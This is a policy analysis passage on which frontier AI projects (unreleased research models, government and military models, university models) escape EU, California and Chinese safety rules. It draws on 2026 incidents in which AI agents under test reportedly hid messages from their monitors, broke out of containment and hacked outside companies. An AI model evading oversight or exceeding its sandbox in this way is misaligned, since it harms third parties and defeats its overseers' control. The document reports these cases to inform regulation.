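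The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed the July tests to measure hacking, so this exclusion may not have applied. It is less clear that the agents deceived anyone. Hiding messages from the staff who monitor the test might count as deception, but breaking through a barrier does not necessarily count. The incident would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The officials' conclusion is defensible, but an OpenAI employee reading the same definition could reasonably have decided to report the incident.

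OpenAI still had to follow its published framework, which must cover internal use. If OpenAI committed in that framework to stopping a test after a containment failure and then continued anyway, the state might have a case even without a reportable incident.

Senator Wiener thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including cases where a model acted on its own and nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack fits this description better than it fits anything in SB 53, though OpenAI could have disputed how much the risk had increased.

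By late August OpenAI was asking for a tougher law too. It had opposed SB 53, Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal, which would require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It would also require better security throughout development. The quoted passages do not include a wider duty to report the monitoring's findings to the state.

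### Would China have required a report?

If a laboratory in Shanghai had run the same test with the same result, China's Interim Measures would not have applied to an unreleased model with no public users. They would not have helped much with a released model either, because their reporting duty mainly covers illegal content that a service produces for the public, not break-ins during internal tests.

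*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identified China and the EU as the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Such a mandate may not cover a model that the developer uses only internally. A duty to report is more likely to come from ordinary cybersecurity law, which requires network operators to report security incidents. The company whose systems the agents broke into would have to report as a victim. The laboratory might also have to report if, as at OpenAI, the agents compromised its own network. But it would be reporting damage to a network, and the authorities might learn little about why the model behaved as it did.

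China's AI ethics measures apply to research whether or not a model is released, so they come closest to covering the model's behaviour. If the project required review, the ethics committee could have suspended it. This gives China a possible check before an accident, which California lacks.

### Should rules apply before release?

Developers and researchers have good reasons to want their experiments left alone. Requiring approval for each test would slow research, and models change so quickly that an approval might be out of date when it arrived. Restricting tests could also make models less safe. OpenAI switched off safeguards for a test in July because leaving them on would have meant measuring the safeguards as much as the model. A developer that faces penalties whenever such a test goes wrong may run fewer of them or choose easier ones. Universities can also appeal to academic freedom,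 which the AI Act recognises in its reasons for exempting science.

These arguments are much stronger against prior approval than against a duty to contain experiments and report failures. Reporting a break-in afterwards does not delay an experiment, and few universities train models large enough to be affected. The July incident also weakens the assumption that a model can do little harm until the public can use it. The unreleased model was at least as dangerous to Hugging Face as a released one, and perhaps more so, because OpenAI's internal tests lacked some of the protections on its products. The Western Journal quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

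Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said of OpenAI that "their own report makes the case against self-monitoring better than we ever could". That is a little unfair, since OpenAI investigated and published a good deal that no law clearly required. But the companies largely set the terms on which the public learned about the incident. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents, and that governments are demanding change.

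GovAI proposes the most detailed alternative. It would extend mandatory reporting to training, evaluation and internal use, and would include near misses (incidents that could have caused harm but did not). Independent investigators would examine the serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, fix what went wrong and share the lessons with the industry. GovAI also suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements that would give developers some legal protection for reporting early and candidly.

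The main difficulty is defining a near miss. Developers deliberately try to make models misbehave, and a laboratory that reported every attempted escape would overwhelm the regulator with routine results. A rule limited to attacks on outsiders, such as the conduct OpenAI wants developers to monitor, would avoid this problem. But it would not have required a report in May or early July, when the agents were misusing OpenAI's own systems and there was still time to protect Hugging Face. A workable rule might cover any containment failure that the test was not designed to produce, even if the agents never leave the company's network. Developers would complain that this exposes ordinary engineering faults to regulators, and some reports would be trivial. That drawback seems small compared with leaving another company to discover the failure.

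Some lawmakers did not want to wait for legislation. On 4 September Wiener, along with Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, called on the leading developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. They said the pact should not replace government action. Huijts warns that an agreement among competitors could raise problems under EU competition law if it restricted innovation or kept out newcomers, though he thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible. A legal duty to report would avoid that problem because developers would not have to make an agreement with one another.

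## Which developers and projects are sheltered at the end of 2026

The table applies the rules in force in December 2026 to six kinds of project that might claim an exemption. It assumes that each model is large enough to count as a frontier model. It also assumes that the developer and its customers are in the jurisdiction named, except in the last row, where the laboratory works only in China. The column for China covers both the Interim Measures and the AI ethics measures.

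| Project | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial laboratory's public model that an army also uses, such as Google's Gemini | Bound: Articles 53 and 55. Article 2(3) exempts only the army's use | Bound: section 22757.12 | Bound for the public service: Article 2 of the Interim Measures |
| The same kind of laboratory's government-only version, such as Claude Gov | Unsettled: Article 2(3) names systems, not models | Partly bound: section 5(d) gives way to federal contracts | Unsettled: Article 2 exempts it from the Interim Measures, but the ethics measures make no exception for military work |
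| AI built by or for a defence ministry or national laboratory, such as FaRADAI | Exempt as a military system: Article 2(3) | Unsettled: the act does not define "person" | Unsettled, for the same reason as above |
| A university or publicly funded research model, such as Bloom | Exempt in-house under Article 2(6); unsettled once published | Bound: no research exemption | Partly bound: exempt under Article 2 until the public can use it, but may need an ethics review |
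| A company's research model never offered to outsiders, such as the one in the Hugging Face attack | Unsettled: Articles 2(8) and 3(63) against Recital 97 | Partly bound: framework and internal-use summaries, but no transparency report | Partly bound, as above |
| A Chinese laboratory's unreleased model | Exempt unless someone uses the system or its output in the EU: Article 2(1) | Unsettled: the definition of a frontier developer has no territorial limit | Partly bound, as above |

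Two of the examples fit their rows only loosely. Anthropic supplies Claude Gov to US agencies, so the EU entry describes what would happen if a European ministry bought something similar. Bloom is far too small for California's act to apply.

### Internal research models in the EU

The most disputed entry is the EU's treatment of research models that companies do not release. In October 2026 four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, its lead negotiator on the AI Act, warned that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission rejected the claim. In the AFP report *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could enforce the law against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market.

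That answer is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's own public statement, in *Scope and objectives*, that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation".

Regnier's answer works for a company that tests a released model alongside an unreleased one, as OpenAI did in July. For an unreleased model tested alone, he needs one of the triggers in Article 2(1), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces: supply in the EU, use of a system by someone based there, or output used there. Harm in the EU is not a trigger. The Commission could argue that the commands an escaped agent sends to a European server are output used in the EU. But Recital 22 describes this output as "intended to be used in the Union", and a developer whose model escapes did not intend it to send those commands.

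The Commission has a better argument once staff use the model for everyday work. Pistillo points out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. A court would probably read this example together with Recital 97's exception for non-essential internal processes.

Google's use of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Gemini models, is internal work that might count as essential. Google credits the agent with making its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the Gemini models it runs on. The exemption matters little here because Gemini is already on the market. A company that did the same work in Dublin with a model it never released would have much more to gain from the exemption, and the Commission would have good reason to contest its claim.

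### National laboratories and Chinese developers in California

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), does not define the "person" who trains a frontier model. This matters for national laboratories, most of which are owned by the federal government but run by universities and companies under contract. These operators are persons in the ordinary sense, so one that trained a large enough model would become a frontier developer, and its contract with the government would fall under section 5(d).

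A laboratory run by federal employees is in a stronger position, because a state generally cannot regulate the federal government without its consent. The legislature was aware of national laboratories, since SB 53 lists them among the institutions that can be represented in the consortium planning CalCompute, but it did not exempt them.

The definition of a frontier developer could also cover Chinese companies, because it does not require the training or the customers to be in California. Read literally, it would oblige a laboratory in Hangzhou that kept its model in-house to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. A court would probably require some link with the state, since American courts generally presume that a state's laws do not govern conduct entirely outside it. The Attorney General would also struggle to collect a penalty from a company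 with no assets in the United States.

The EU's territorial rules are clearer. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the AI Office will monitor Chinese companies such as DeepSeek as well as American ones. But if DeepSeek trained a stronger model and used it only in China, the AI Act would not apply to that model, though it would still apply to the ones DeepSeek offered in Europe. The main check on the unreleased model's behaviour would be China's ethics review.

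### Defence projects after the grant ends

The European Defence Fund pays for military research and development by European companies. Besliu describes two of its AI projects. FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI that works with little data, involves several companies, including the German sensor maker HENSOLDT. The Spanish company Indra leads EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks.

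The Commission's role ends with the project. After that, Article 2(3) excludes the systems from the AI Office's oversight for as long as they have only military uses, so any supervision depends on the governments that buy them. Besliu contrasts this with the Pentagon, where the Chief Digital and AI Office oversees systems centrally from development through deployment. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify told her that constitutional limits and national sovereignty prevent the EU from copying this arrangement. The American office is less independent than the comparison suggests, though, because it belongs to the department that uses the systems.

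EU-GUARDIAN seems the more likely of the two to affect civilians, because detecting an intruder on a military network is much the same task as detecting one on a hospital's. Indra already aims one product, IndraMind, at both defence operations and civil infrastructure. If Indra used technology from EU-GUARDIAN in a product for an electricity grid, the Act would apply to that product. But no EU body would be following the technology closely enough to know where it came from, and regulators might have trouble reconstructing how Indra had trained it.

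Besliu does not report any such transfer, but she says neither company has explained how it keeps military-funded work separate from its civilian products. HENSOLDT, which makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft, told her it had not deployed the computers or the sensors for civilian purposes. It referred her questions about FaRADAI to the project's coordinator and the EU authorities.

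Neither project looks like frontier work. Their combined funding is €31.5 million, well below the $100 million threshold that California's vetoed SB 1047 set for computing costs alone. AI designed for scarce data is also very different from a model trained on much of the internet. The EU's unsettled question about military models would apply to the projects only if a participant built or adapted a general-purpose model for them.

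### How much frontier work is exempt

Official records do not show which developers and projects are sheltered, because the EU, California and China do not require developers to register their use of an exemption. The pre-market exemption almost certainly covers the most work, since every frontier model goes through development before release, while only some are supplied to armed forces and very few are used only for scientific research.

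The incidents of 2026 suggest that a lot can go wrong before a model goes on sale. By September, Google had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing that a model had broken into real companies' systems during a security test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems after finding information online and guessing login details. The pre-market exemption may not have covered all these tests, because at least one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale.

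University models are usually much smaller. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with Bloom's 176 billion parameters would therefore need about 9.5 trillion tokens to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, and about 95 trillion to reach California's. Bloom's developers used far less text. A university could reach the EU's threshold with enough public computing power, but the typical academic project falls far below it.

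Some of the most clearly scientific models would fall outside the frontier rules even without the research exemption. Pistillo gives the example of a model that Google DeepMind built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. It simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies, which helps researchers study how an animal's brain, body and environment produce its behaviour. The model does only one kind of thing, so it is not general-purpose, and its developers would have no frontier-model duties for it.

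Less is known about models that governments train themselves. The best-documented defence arrangements, such as Claude Gov and the French agreement with Mistral, rely on commercial developers' models. This doesn't rule out large classified training runs, which a government would have little reason to announce.

Developers also show little sign of openly relying on an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission early on their incidents, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A company may see no advantage in announcing that safety rules didn't apply to a model that attacked outsiders. It can cooperate voluntarily and raise the exemption only if it has to dispute a fine.

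California may soon publish some relevant figures, because from January 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The office's reporting form must record whether an incident involved a company's internal use of a model. But the law defines reportable incidents so narrowly that the first report could contain almost nothing even if laboratories had many serious failures.

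### Exempt projects inside regulated companies

An exemption for one project does not exempt the developer. OpenAI must meet the AI Act's duties for Sol whether or not its research model is exempt, and Anthropic's work for intelligence agencies does not change its duties for the public versions of Claude.

Those duties also give regulators a reason to request information. OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were not enough. Mondaq gives Article 91 as the legal basis for these requests, and a company with no model on the market could have replied that the article did not apply to it.

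Pistillo notes that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must also report whether they have used a public model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which could include secret ones.

The EU's duties apply model by model, so a company with ten frontier models could owe them for only three. In California, a large developer's framework would have to cover all ten.

Developers with nothing on the market have the most protection. In the EU, a laboratory that trains models only for its own experiments may not count as a provider, though a single commercial release would subject it to the duties for model providers. In California, the same laboratory has few duties if its revenue is below $500 million.

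Regulators may be unable to examine a model even when its developer's duties are clear. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026, after four or five meetings with Anthropic, the Commission still could not test the model, although the UK's AI Security Institute could. The New Indian Express adds that the EU needed months to get a test, following US export-control orders. A limited release in the EU can delay outside scrutiny for much of the time a model is new, though it is not an exemption.

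### Ways to narrow the exemptions

The simplest reform would be a confidential register. Any developer that trained a frontier model under an exemption would file a short notice stating the size of the training run, the exemption it relied on and who was responsible. Regulators could then count exempt projects and question doubtful claims. Defence ministries would object that foreign intelligence services would want to steal a list of their most capable models. The risk would be reduced, but not eliminated, if each government kept its own list of military projects and shared only the totals.

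Starting the EU's systemic-risk duties before release would be a larger change. Zhang Ying (2026), writing for the Chinese publication Internet Law Review, expects regulators to create a category of "quasi-providers" with duties during training and testing. These developers would monitor their models' written reasoning, isolate tests behind two layers of network barriers and report security incidents.

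The main problem is jurisdiction, because the EU has a weak claim to regulate a training run in San Francisco for a model that may never reach Europe. The EU could limit the duties to companies that already sell a frontier model there. It should then count affiliates together, as California does for revenue, or a company could avoid the duties by moving its research to a subsidiary. A new laboratory with no products would still be exempt. The AI Office would also have many more projects to supervise with a staff of about 125, which Benifei already considers far too few.

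For military AI, the EU could amend Article 2(3) to cover models expressly, provided that evaluators with security clearances examine each one. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi told Besliu that military systems themselves need prohibitions, safeguards and oversight, not just the systems that later reach civilians. But an ordinary safety evaluation might reject a model for having the capabilities an army wants. A cyber command, for example, wants a model that can break into networks. The evaluators would therefore have to focus on whether the army can protect the model from theft and whether its operators can stop it. Even this limited check would need the support of national governments, which spent three years widening the exclusion.

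The EU has more freedom to set conditions on its own money. The Defence Fund could require companies to keep records of their training data and tests for as long as a system is in use, and to notify the Commission before they put the technology into a civilian product. Because these duties would be terms of a grant, each government would remain in charge of its own armed forces. Companies might not apply, because a duty that lasts for decades is a lot to accept for a share of €13.5 million, especially if a national ministry offers similar funding without it. The fund could reduce the burden by ending the duty once a company has shown that a civilian product meets the AI Act.

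California could require developers that rely on section 5(d) to tell the Attorney General, in confidence, which duties they have dropped. It could also limit the section to contract terms that an agency needs for security. The federal government would probably answer that a state has no authority to review its contracts, and the Trump administration is already trying to override state AI laws. The state might avoid part of that dispute by asking only for a list of the dropped duties, without requesting the contract.

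This change would need a new law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The required review does not cover "deploy" or "catastrophic risk", whose definitions contain the exceptions for evaluation and for lawful federal activity.

China's ministries could act without new legislation by adding models with dangerous hacking or biological capabilities to the list for expert ethics review. Laboratories would then have to test for those capabilities to find out whether they needed the review, and the testing would be useful in itself. However, the results might stay secret, and foreign governments would have little reason to trust them. Chinese developers could also complain that the review slowed them down while their American competitors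 faced no similar requirement.

Liability law could cover many exempt projects without lawmakers having to define science or defence. The EU shelved a proposal that would have made it easier to hold AI providers accountable for harm, and Benifei and his three colleagues want lawmakers to address the gap. Under a suitable law, a company whose unreleased model broke into a hospital's network might have to pay for the damage even if the AI Act did not apply to the test. But compensation comes only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Liability would be more useful against break-ins like those of 2026, where the damage is small enough for a developer to pay for and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to build a better sandbox.
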